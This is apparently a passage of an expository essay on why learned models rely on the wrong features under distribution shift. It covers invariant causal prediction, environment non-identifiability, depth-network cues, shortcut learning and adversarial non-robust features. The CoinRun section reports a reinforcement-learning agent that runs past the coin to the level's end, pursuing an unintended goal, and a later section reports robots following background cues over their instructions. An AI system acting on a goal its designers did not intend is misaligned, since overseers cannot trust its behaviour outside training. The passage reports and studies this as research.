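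In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues prove a version of this result for any set of features whose link to the target is the same everywhere. When the relationships are linear, a predictor based on the direct causes misses only the noise in the target, so its error is the same in every environment. In an environment where the remaining features are pure noise, the direct causes contain all the available information, so no other predictor can do better there. Every other predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least as large as the causal predictor's. In the toxin example with *v* = 10, replacing the symptom scores with random numbers of the same spread raises the error of the two-feature predictor from 0.9 to about 36, while the error from exposure alone stays at 10.

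The usual form of the theorem makes four assumptions:

- The features include every direct cause of the target, and no hidden factor affects both the features and the target.
- The way the causes produce the target is the same in the new environment.
- The features may change without limit.
- The designers care about the worst case and not the average.

Christiansen and colleagues relax the first assumption by allowing hidden factors. They show that the causal predictor still has the best worst-case performance if at least one of the possible interventions breaks the link between those factors and the features. The second assumption is harder to do without. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that nobody can test it on training data, since it is about the new environment, and they doubt that anything useful can be proved about unseen environments without a similar assumption.

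Taken literally, the theorem has a strange implication for a car's camera. Nothing in the image causes an obstacle, so if obstacles are equally common everywhere, the predictor with the best worst-case performance ignores the camera and always reports the base rate. This is correct if someone can replace the image with any other image, since they can then make it worthless as evidence, but that is the wrong worst case to design for in almost every car.

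A change may have to be large before a predictor does better without the effects. Suppose the staff at a new hospital add the same amount to every symptom score. With *v* = 10, the predictor that uses both exposure and symptoms remains the better one until that amount exceeds √11, or about 3.3. The scores have a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a change of that size would be conspicuous.

Anchor regression is designed for changes of limited size. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) explains that the method is ordinary least squares when its tuning parameter is zero and, under suitable conditions, approaches the causal predictor as the parameter goes to infinity. At values in between, it minimises the worst-case error over interventions up to a certain strength. *Anchor regression* (2018) points out that robust prediction and learning about causes can be different goals.

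Someone has to choose the strength of the interventions to guard against. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of a predictor tuned to a given range of interventions is never larger than the causal predictor's within that range, but can be larger outside it. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) constructs a case in which even the predictor that uses all the stable features does not have the smallest worst-case error. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, accept the theorem but doubt that ordinary tabular data meet its assumptions.

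### From variables to pixels

Invariant causal prediction works on variables that somebody has already picked out, such as exposure and symptoms. Pixels are not variables of this kind, because the same pixel can show part of a cow in one picture and part of a field in the next. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) points out that a theorem that singles out the causal predictor likewise assumes direct access to the causal variables.

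Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization to get around this. One part of a network turns the image into a representation, and a classifier turns the representation into a label. The network is trained to find a representation that predicts well and for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment.

Their motivating example is telling cows from camels. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the pictures show cows and half show camels. In one country, 80% of the cows are on grass and 80% of the camels are on sand. In the other, both figures are 90%. A representation that keeps only the background fails, because the probability of "cow" given grass is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other, so no single classifier can give the right probability in both. A representation that keeps only the animal's shape passes if the probability of "cow" given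 that shape is the same in both countries.

Checking every possible classifier would be impractical, so the working version of the method adds a penalty to the ordinary error. For each environment, the penalty measures how quickly the error would change if one scaled the output slightly up or down. If scaling would reduce the error in some environment, the classifier isn't optimal there.

None of this works on a shuffled dataset. Developers routinely pool and shuffle their data, though Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". After shuffling, the data no longer show that cows stood on grass 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another.

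### One distribution, two histories

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) use a small example in *ZIN* to show that, in general, no method can work out the environments after the data have been pooled, or do without them.

Each item in the example has a shape, a colour and a label, each either 0 or 1. Two environments each supply half the data, and there are two accounts of how the data arose.

On the shape account, a fair coin decides the shape. The label matches the shape with probability 0.75 in both environments. The colour then matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, which averages 0.85 in the pooled data. On this account, shape is the invariant feature and colour is spurious.

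On the colour account, a fair coin flip determines the colour. The label matches the colour with probability 0.85 in both environments. The shape matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, which averages 0.75, so colour is the invariant feature and shape is spurious.

On either account, whether the colour matches the label is independent of whether the shape does, so the pooled shares are simple products.

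| Which features match the label | Shape account | Colour account | Share of pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

The shares add up to 1, and both accounts treat 0 and 1 alike, so these four numbers fix the joint distribution. The two accounts therefore produce the same pooled data, and more pooled examples would not help to choose between them.

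The stable feature is easy to identify when the environments are kept separate. If shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments while colour goes from 80% to 90%, shape is the stable feature. Colour is the stable one if it stays at 85% while shape goes from 80% to 70%.

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to pooled data in general. Whenever some features are invariant and others spurious, there is a different way of dividing them, with at least one of the spurious features now among the invariant ones, and a process based on that division that generates the same distribution. The proof exchanges the roles of the features. Write *V* for an invariant feature and *S* for a spurious one. Any joint distribution can be factored as

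*P*(*S*) × *P*(*Y* | *S*) × *P*(*V* | *Y*, *S*),

so one can generate the same data by drawing the spurious feature first, then a label that depends on it, and then the feature that used to be invariant.

The theorem applies to almost any dataset because it places so few constraints on the alternative process. For example, it allows a process in which the background of a photograph determines whether there is a cow, and the animal then appears accordingly. Anyone who knows about cows can rule this out, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the pooled data.

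### Coloured digits

The example is modelled on Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made by colouring a standard collection of handwritten digits red or green. Its labels follow the shape account. Lin and colleagues made a second version whose labels follow the colour account, then trained several methods on both. In the final test, they made the spurious feature match the label only 10% of the time.

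| Method | Told the environments? | Accuracy when shape is invariant | Accuracy when colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the invariant feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduced environment inference, which first trains an ordinary classifier. It then sorts the training examples into two artificial environments, chosen to make whatever the classifier relies on look as unstable as possible, and runs an invariant learning method on them. On Colored MNIST, the ordinary classifier relies mostly on colour, so environment inference learns to avoid using colour, even when colour is the right feature.

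The pooled training data have the same mix of shapes, colours and labels in both versions, so a method that sees only those data should learn much the same rule each time, and no amount of tuning would make it succeed in both. A rule that follows shape should score about 75% in one test and 10% in the other, and a rule that follows colour should score 10% and 85%. The methods without environments all came fairly close to one of these patterns. The experiment is therefore mainly a check that real networks behave as the arithmetic requires.

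Creager and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation, writing that their method needs either prior knowledge of the spurious feature or a reference classifier that extracts it. In effect, the method assumes that the feature ordinary training prefers is the wrong one. This is often true because shortcuts tend to be easy to learn, but some of the right features are easy to learn too.

### Which factors are there at all?

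A similar result applies to identifying the features, before anyone asks which of them to trust. Unsupervised disentanglement is the attempt to recover the separate factors that produced a set of unlabelled images, such as an object's size and position. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. If the true factors are independent, infinitely many other sets of independent factors, each set mixing the true ones, would give exactly the same distribution of images.

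In the simplest case, size *s* and position *p* are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. Then (*s* + *p*)/√2 and (*s* − *p*)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve, so a learner that describes every image by these two mixtures fits the data as well as one that uses size and position. We learned by moving objects that their position can change without their size changing, which may be why the mixtures seem unnatural to us.

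### How different must the environments be?

Recording the environments makes the problem solvable in principle, but a few environments may not be enough. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the original guarantee for invariant risk minimization covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out what happens when these conditions fail. They assume unlimited data from each environment, and a label that influences some features the same way everywhere and others differently in different environments. In the linear case, the method finds the right predictor if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise it relies on varying features, and a predictor that uses only those can even have a lower training error than the right one. If ten properties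 of a road scene vary from place to place, the method needs footage from at least eleven places, and real images probably have far more than ten such properties.

The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can behave almost exactly like the right one on the training environments, and so avoid the penalty, but behave like an ordinarily trained one on nearly all inputs from sufficiently different environments. If the varying correlations are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. They don't show that training will always find such a predictor, and invariant risk minimization did succeed on the coloured digits with only two environments.

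Rosenfeld and colleagues decline to call their varying features "spurious", because a correlation between a label and its effect is not spurious in the statistical sense. They also note that their data would not show whether the label causes the stable features or the reverse. Their method depends on the relationship being stable, so a car's outline could count as a stable feature even though the car causes it. However, they hold the base rate of the labels fixed, and the outline would no longer count as invariant if one environment were the quiet road described earlier.

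More recent theorems are about how much the environments differ. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that if the training environments are very similar, and spurious features already give a low error, the practical penalty can accept those features as invariant. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, define a number, γ, that measures how far the spurious features shift between environments. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. If it is positive and the shifts cover enough directions, then in one setting they analyse, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

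1 / (number of environments × γ²).

Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, but doubling the differences between them cuts it to a quarter. A team with footage from forty similar suburbs might therefore learn more by filming one city in the snow than by filming another similar suburb.

Zhou and colleagues also construct problems, with as few as two environments, in which the data are sufficient to identify the invariant feature and an exhaustive search would find it. But no reasonably fast algorithm can find it if, as they assume, a related search problem is hard. They don't derive that assumption from better-established ones, and the result is about worst cases, so it may not apply to ordinary photographs.

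None of this work weakens Lin and colleagues' theorem, because all of it assumes a record of the environments. According to the same work, such a record is of little use if the environments hardly differ.

### What could break the tie?

If pooled data can't settle which features are invariant, something else must, and it matters whether that is merely a human preference or a fact someone could have measured.

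Environment labels are mostly facts that anyone can check, such as which hospital took a scan or in which month, but people choose whether to group the scans by hospital, month or machine. Peters and colleagues show that a badly chosen grouping need not do much harm, because their guarantee against false causes still holds, though the method will probably report fewer causes. But Lin and colleagues prove that grouping examples by the label being predicted makes even the true invariant features look unstable.

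Auxiliary variables, such as the time or place of each observation, are a substitute that is easier to obtain. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, learns how to divide the data with them. These variables must not help to predict the target once the invariant features are known. For every spurious feature, there must also be some way to split the data with them so that the feature's link to the target differs between the parts.

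They tried this on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect smiles and gender was a misleading cue. In the worst test environment, ordinary training had an accuracy of 48%. ZIN also reached 48% with one extra annotation, such as whether the person looked young, and 67% with seven. Invariant risk minimization reached 75% with environments based on gender itself. In another test, on identifying vegetation in Africa from satellite data after training on other continents, location worked better than climate as the extra information (66% against 62.5%). The researchers' explanation is that climate helps to predict vegetation directly, which the extra information must not do.

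Whether time or climate meets that condition is a fact about the world, but nobody can check it directly in the same data, because the condition refers to the invariant features that the method is supposed to find. People have to judge it from what they know about weather and plants, and their judgment is a prior that could be shown to be false.

Experiments come closest to settling the matter by measurement. To choose between the shape and colour accounts, one could recolour some digits before they are labelled and see whether the labels change. They would change only if the colour account were right. But the experimenter must still think of changing the colour, and experiments cannot show which changes will occur in the future. Christiansen and colleagues prove that without some restriction on the possible interventions, the training data may not determine, even approximately, which predictor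 has the best worst-case performance.

Simplicity does not decide between the shape and colour accounts, because each has one coin toss and three other probabilities. More specific assumptions can help. Bühlmann lists several that can identify causes without a large number of environments, for instance that relationships are nonlinear in certain ways or that noise does not follow a bell curve. These are claims about nature, and the data can count against some of them. But a dataset that fits such an assumption may also fit a different causal account in which the assumption is false, so confidence in the assumption has to come partly from other cases where the causes are already known.

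In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) describes a more general connection, which he takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Anyone who specifies which features of a problem are relevant also specifies which changes leave it essentially the same, and vice versa. If colour is irrelevant to which digit an image shows, recolouring the image is a harmless change. Someone who lists the changes a system should withstand has therefore said a good deal about which features it should use.

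Measurements, as well as human choice, can break this apparent circle, as an example from physics shows. Physicists used to assume that an object's length and the time between two events were the same for all observers, however they were moving. Measurements showed that they had the wrong set of transformations, and that only a particular combination of distance and time is the same for everyone. The old assumption was a human prior, and correcting it required measurements from conditions in which the old and new assumptions gave different predictions.

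## Laboratory tests of which features networks use

An experimenter can find out which of two cues a network relies on by testing it on inputs where the cues point to different answers, as with the stars and moons, and seeing which cue the output follows. Van Dijk and de Croon used this method on networks that judge distance in their 2019 study, which includes the fridge and dog examples.

### How MonoDepth judged distance

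A toy car nearby and a real car far away can look identical in a photograph, so a network that estimates distance from one image has to rely on cues. Van Dijk and de Croon studied four such networks using KITTI, a collection of driving footage from a car-mounted camera. They ran their most detailed tests on one of them, MonoDepth, which Clément Godard and colleagues published in 2017.

Two cues seemed likely to matter. Let *f* be the camera's focal length in pixels. If an object is really *H* metres tall and takes up *h* pixels in the image, its distance is

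*Z* = *f* *H* / *h*.

But if the camera is *Y* metres above a flat road, and the object meets the road *y* pixels below the horizon, its distance is also

*Z* = *f* *Y* / *y*.

One formula calculates a car's distance from its size in the image, which requires knowing how big cars are. A second uses how far below the horizon the car touches the road. For example, if the camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and is 1.5 metres above the road, a car that touches the road 50 pixels below the horizon is 21 metres away. The second formula works for any object, but it requires a flat road and a camera whose height and tilt are known.

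In ordinary footage both formulas give the same answer. To find out which one the networks use, van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars from some images into others 1,862 times, then moved each car in steps to three times its original distance. When they changed both size and position, three of the four networks tracked the distance well. When they changed only the position, the networks' estimates were still roughly right. When they changed only the size, none of the networks' estimates changed.

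Position is a good cue only if the network accounts for the camera's tilt, and the networks did so only partly. When the true horizon moved by one pixel, the horizon implied by MonoDepth's output moved by about 0.6 pixels on average. In a second test, van Dijk and de Croon imitated larger tilts by cropping the images at different heights, and the figure was 0.71. If a bump in the road raised everything in the image by 10 pixels and a network corrected for only 6 of them, it would put the car from the example at about 23 metres instead of 21.

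A network that uses only the point where an object touches the ground should locate objects it has never seen. MonoDepth detected triangles pasted onto the road, including a plain black one, but it missed a fridge and a dog and showed flat road where they stood.

Colour did not explain this, since giving everything false colours barely affected MonoDepth's accuracy. The researchers then removed parts of a car. MonoDepth still detected the car without its middle, but without the bottom edge it detected only two thin objects where the sides had been. That suggested it was relying on the dark band under the car. To test this, they pasted simple shapes into 60 scenes and varied the brightness and thickness of the lower edge. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the estimated distance was within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not produce this result, although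 it contrasted with the road about as strongly. So the cue was darkness and not just contrast, which a test with a shadow alone could not have shown. When they put black shadows under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

Relying on vertical position was sound inference on the car that recorded the footage, because the formula is exact on a flat road and works for objects of unknown size. When the camera was tilted, the same networks still produced orderly depth maps, but with the wrong distances, which is misgeneralization in the strict sense. The rule also fails for some objects with any camera. A pole sticking out of the back of a lorry at camera height appears level with the horizon, so the formula would put it infinitely far away.

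Whether a network should rely on the dark band depends on whether it infers a car from the band or a clear road from the band's absence. Van Dijk and de Croon found such shadows under almost every car in KITTI, so by day a dark band is good evidence of a car. But MonoDepth missed the fridge because it treated a missing band as a clear road. The sun-and-cloud calculation showed that this inference is unsafe wherever obstacles may cast no visible shadow.

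### What later networks do

Van Dijk and de Croon could not say whether these tendencies came from the training footage or from the design of the networks. Mortimer and Wünsche (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the tests on DPT, which uses a newer network design called a transformer. DPT detected the fridge with or without a shadow. It still used the point of contact with the ground, though less heavily than MonoDepth, and it still ignored apparent size. But DPT had also been trained on a much larger mixture of datasets before it was trained on KITTI, so the comparison doesn't show whether the design or the data removed the need for a shadow.

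Detectors can still misjudge distance when they rely on an object's vertical position in the image. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a detector trained with a camera at car height in a driving simulator with the camera 0.76 metres higher, as on a truck. Its score for placing cars in three dimensions fell from 53.8 to 7.2. When the researchers gave it the true distances and left its other estimates alone, the score rose to 39.0, so distance was the largest source of error. Raising the camera moves every object down in the image, and a network that has learned "lower means nearer" then underestimates the distance. Calculating distance from the ground plane gave errors in the opposite direction, so Kumar and colleagues built a detector that averages the two estimates, and it did considerably better at heights it had not trained on.

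Apparent size wouldn't be a safe replacement because, as *GVDepth* points out, a network that relies on size has to assume a focal length, so it will go wrong when the lens changes. Each cue is stable under only some changes of camera.

More recent depth networks do seem to use size. For *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026) made images in which only one or two cues showed whether an object was nearer or farther than its neighbours. Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth network, was right about 99% of the time when the only cue was height in the image, and about 91% when it was relative size. Its average over all the single cues was 65%, so the other cues, including light and shadow, must on average have helped it much less.

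These results leave open whether newer networks have information about shadows. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 vision models by training a small classifier, called a probe, on each model's internal activity. One task was to decide whether a given shadow belonged to a given object. Depth Anything V2 ranked first overall across the six cues, and models that did well on the cues also tended to estimate depth well. But a successful probe shows that information is present in a network, not that the network's output depends on it.

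A network can encode a feature accurately and still rely mostly on another. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven models that answer questions about pictures which of two objects was closer. In some computer-generated scenes, the object lower in the image was the farther one. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 42.8% of these correctly, worse than guessing, although a probe could read the correct order from its internal activity 99% of the time. Strengthening that internal signal, in whichever direction it already pointed, raised the model's accuracy to 71.4%. So the signal could affect the answer, but the objects' position in the image normally outweighed it. The same edit helped less on real photographs, and it made some other models less accurate.

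Vertical position is a reasonable cue to distance in ordinary pictures. In the photographs Zou and Marttinen used, the lower of two objects was closer in 76.3% of the pairs with a clear difference in height, while the larger was closer in only 58.1% of the pairs with a clear difference in size. The models erred by relying on vertical position when they had better information.

Models can also detect shadows without making full use of them. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) found that the best models could say whether a visible shadow fell to the left or the right about 90% of the time. The researchers then showed the models two versions of a photograph, one with an object and its shadow mirrored so that the shadow no longer matched the light in the scene. Nearly all of the 21 models scored close to 50% when asked which version was physically correct.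 The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 63%, and people scored 91%. A model like this could learn that shadows go with objects and still be unable to tell a real shadow from a badly painted one.

### Predictivity and availability

A network can rely on position more than size even when both predict distance. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain such biases with two quantities: a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

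To vary predictivity and availability separately, the researchers generated artificial data. Each example had a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature. The core feature's sign matched the label's 90% of the time, and the researchers set the shortcut's rate anywhere from just above 50% to 90%. They then multiplied each feature by a scale factor and combined the two into an input of 100 numbers. A larger factor makes a feature account for more of the input but no more informative, so it raises availability without changing predictivity.

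Some use of the shortcut is correct, and the design makes it possible to say how much. Within each class, the two features had a correlation of 0.6. If *m* is a feature's average value when the label is +1, the best possible classifier gives the two features weights in the proportions

(*m*₍shortcut₎ − 0.6 *m*₍core₎) : (*m*₍core₎ − 0.6 *m*₍shortcut₎).

For a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, the averages are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the core feature should get about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. For a shortcut that is right 78% of the time, the correct weight is roughly zero, because the shortcut predicts the label well by itself but adds almost nothing once the core feature is known. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how far a network's reliance on the shortcut exceeded that of the best classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1.

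When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the more available feature even though it was less predictive. One example network had an excess reliance of 0.53. Adding layers made the bias worse. Purely linear networks were nearly free of it, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to cause it.

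Their theory predicts that one kind of nonlinear network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale factor and *m*. The network would therefore be more sensitive to a feature that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time if the first feature's scale factor were more than about 1.24 times the second's. The proof involves several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theory is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

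The same thing happened with images. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and a standard image network favoured the circle when it was bigger, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. They also trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land and water backgrounds, with the bird itself 99% predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much more than the best classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each reduced the problem.

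In real photographs, however, experimenters do not set a background's availability directly. Hermann and colleagues infer it from the excess reliance it is supposed to explain, which would be circular if they had not also changed the backgrounds themselves. A feature's availability may also not be fully separable from its correlation with the true label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose as that correlation rose.

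This is one of the few designs that define "relying too much" without reference to anyone's intentions, because the excess is an error by the standard of the training distribution itself. Correcting it would not satisfy everyone, though, because the best classifier for photographs in which water birds usually appear on water still relies partly on the water.

### The coin at the end of the level

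Hermann and colleagues could work out the correct weights because one feature was more predictive than the other. If both features are perfect predictors, the training data don't determine the correct weights. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied an example in the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

The player in CoinRun starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and those that lead to reward become more likely. They rewarded the agent only for touching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it often went straight past the coin to the end of the level.

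It is easy to see why training allowed this. Imagine a second reward, for reaching the end of the level, that the agent never actually received. In the training levels the coin was always at the end, so any run that earned one reward would have earned the other. For every policy π, meaning every way of choosing actions, it follows that

expected coin reward under π = expected end-of-level reward under π.

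The learning algorithm adjusts the agent using only the rewards its actions bring in, so it would have made exactly the same adjustments if the designers had been rewarding the agent for reaching the end. More training on such levels could not have helped, just as more pooled data could not have distinguished between relying on shape and relying on colour in Colored MNIST. Something other than the rewards must have determined which behaviour the agent learned, probably the fact that running to the right is much easier to learn than recognising a coin.

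When the researchers moved the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test. Those were the only training levels in which running to the end and finding the coin brought different rewards.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing the wrong goal, but a weaker claim would fit the behaviour equally well, for instance that the agent had habits such as moving right and jumping over obstacles. On either description, the experiment shows that the agent's route did not depend much on where the coin was, and that this was compatible with a perfect record in training.

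In the same paper, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem. It isn't clear that there was a right choice, since the reward had never distinguished colour from shape and the researchers had no particular use for either object. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports results from over a thousand agents trained on a simplified version of the task. Their preference could change when only the random seed differed between training runs.

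### Robots that follow the background

Telling a system what to do does not always avoid this problem. The robots in *When Listening Becomes Easier* received a written instruction in the style of spoken language with every task, and many of them ignored it.

In the main simulated experiment, the two tasks involved picking up a bowl from different places, and the misleading cue was the camera angle. Each task had its own angle in training, and the researchers swapped the angles for the test. They also tried a training method called task scrubbing, described below.

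| Model | Followed the camera angle | Completed the instructed task | Followed the angle, after scrubbing | Completed the task, after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 73% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% | 4% | 0% | 64% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 28% | 28% |

All of these models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone do not explain the differences between them. SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 differ only in the vision-language model they are built on, and that difference changed the rate of following the wrong cue from 0% to 45%. SmolVLA's low rate does not show competence, because it failed nine times in ten even without scrubbing.

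The researchers saw similar behaviour with a physical robot that had to place a cup to the left or right. In training, purple cups went left and green cups went right. When the colour contradicted the instruction, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour in 17.5% of trials. When the training demonstrations for the left-hand task also had a blue towel in the background, it followed the visual cues in every trial. These figures come from one trained model per condition, but the increase is what one would expect from Hermann and colleagues' account. The instruction and the colour each already predicted the correct side perfectly in training, so the towel could make the visual cues easier to use but not more predictive.

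The researchers blocked information from the image at one layer at a time to see where the cue took effect. In the early layers, the image pushed the robot's planned action towards the task that matched the cue. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted the action back towards the instructed task in later layers. This correction was weak or absent in models that followed the cue.

Task scrubbing adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the visual part of the network, and continually trains the visual part to make those predictions fail. This makes the visual signal an unstable guide to the task, so the instruction becomes easier to use. After training, a new probe could still identify the task from the visual part, so scrubbing had changed which information the robot used without removing its ability to detect the task visually. But in one of three training runs, π0.5 still followed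 the camera angle about 90% of the time, and the method requires someone to label the tasks and decide that the instruction should take priority.

### By what standard is it an error?

All of these experiments show which features a system uses, at least on the test pictures. A network may behave differently on pasted or computer-generated pictures than on natural ones. Zou and Marttinen found smaller effects in photographs, partly because photographs rarely contain conflicts as extreme as the ones they constructed.

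Calling a network's use of a feature an error requires a standard, and in most of these cases the standard came from outside the training data. The depth networks were wrong about distances that someone could measure with a tape. The CoinRun agent was wrong because its designers wanted it to get the coin. If they had wanted it to finish levels, the same behaviour would have been a success. The robots were wrong because people are entitled to have their instructions followed. But if a robot had no instruction, and the blue towel was always out when purple cups went left, relying on the towel to decide where a cup goes would be sensible.

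These standards depend on human preference to different degrees. The distance to a fridge is the same whatever anyone wants, but how accurate a car needs to be depends partly on what people want. The choice between a yellow gem and a red line seems to be purely a matter of preference.

In each of these experiments, a person can see both cues and consider which one should count, but that isn't always possible.

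### Patterns that people can't see

An attacker can make an image classifier label a dog as a cat by changing the picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) disputed many researchers' view that such mistakes are a kind of malfunction.

They treat a feature as a function *g* that turns an image *x* into a number, and write the label *y* as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

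average of *y* · *g*(*x*) > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst change δ from a set of permitted small changes:

average of [ minimum over δ of *y* · *g*(*x* + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful for prediction, but an invisible change to the pixels can make it stop being useful. The shape of a dog's head is presumably robust, since such a change can't remove it. The surprising claim was that ordinary photographs also contain many non-robust features, and that networks use them because they help with prediction.

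In the main experiment, the researchers took a picture, say of a dog, and picked another class, say "cat". They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so to a person the photographs look mislabelled. They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

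| Training images | CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class always changed to the next one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% or 11%. The last row is the most telling because, in that version, all pictures of dogs, for example, had the same wrong label. A network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would have given that wrong label to every dog in the test. To get 43.7% right, the network must have learned some other feature of the altered pictures that was also present in untouched photographs and was associated with the correct class there.

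Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill* in the same year. Gabriel Goh found that in the version with random classes, some information about robust features had leaked into the training images, so non-robust features account for only part of the 63.3%. The leak does not explain the result from the version with the fixed change of class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful about ordinary photographs. This means some adversarial examples are just bugs, and Ilyas and colleagues had shown only that others are not.

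In a later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. Non-robust features were much less useful there than robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features resemble shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. The original result still holds, since the patterns did predict the classes of ordinary photographs, but the patterns now look less like general facts about dogs and cats.

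Non-robust features only partly meet the criterion of stability. Their link to the class holds in new photographs from the same source, which is what most classifiers are tested on, but it fails once someone has a reason to tamper with the pixels. This might matter a great deal for a program that reads road signs, though it may hardly matter for one that sorts holiday pictures.

### Artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* that we don't yet know enough to say whether we should train networks to ignore these patterns. A pattern might be a real property of the object that people can't see, or it might be noise. Buckner points out that it might also be an artefact, something that arises from the interaction between the object and the process that observes it.

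The Doppler shift, for example, can be misleading or informative depending on what one knows about its origin. When an ambulance drives past, its siren seems to drop in pitch, although the siren hasn't changed. Similarly, light from a galaxy that is moving away from us reaches a telescope with a longer wavelength than it started with. An astronomer who took the redder light for a property of the stars would draw false conclusions about them, but one who knows what causes the shift can use it to calculate how fast the galaxy is moving.

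Buckner suggests that some non-robust features may be like this. If so, researchers would lose information by discarding all of them, but it would be reckless to trust them all. Researchers need a theory for sorting these patterns by origin and determining when they can rely on each kind. This matters most in science, where people increasingly use networks to find patterns too complicated for them to see, and where the fact that no human would use a pattern is a poor reason to reject a prediction based on it.

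The second network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment was tested on photographs that no network had altered, so the patterns that predict the class of those photographs are in the photographs themselves. They can still be artefacts in Buckner's sense, even if the network's processing did not create them. The Doppler shift is likewise present in the light that reaches the telescope. A pattern can be in the data and still result from how someone collected them, for example from the way a camera or a compression program treats fur. But this makes Buckner's category so broad that calling something an artefact does little to settle whether to use it.

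The analogy is also weaker than it looks. Astronomers learned what the Doppler shift meant from a theory of waves and from comparing starlight with light from the same elements in a laboratory, not from the shift's success in prediction. Researchers had no comparable theory or reference for the non-robust features. The 43.7% result shows that such patterns exist and are useful, but not what produces them. Li and colleagues' finding gives some support to Buckner's suspicion that the patterns depend on how a network learns, but it doesn't identify their source.

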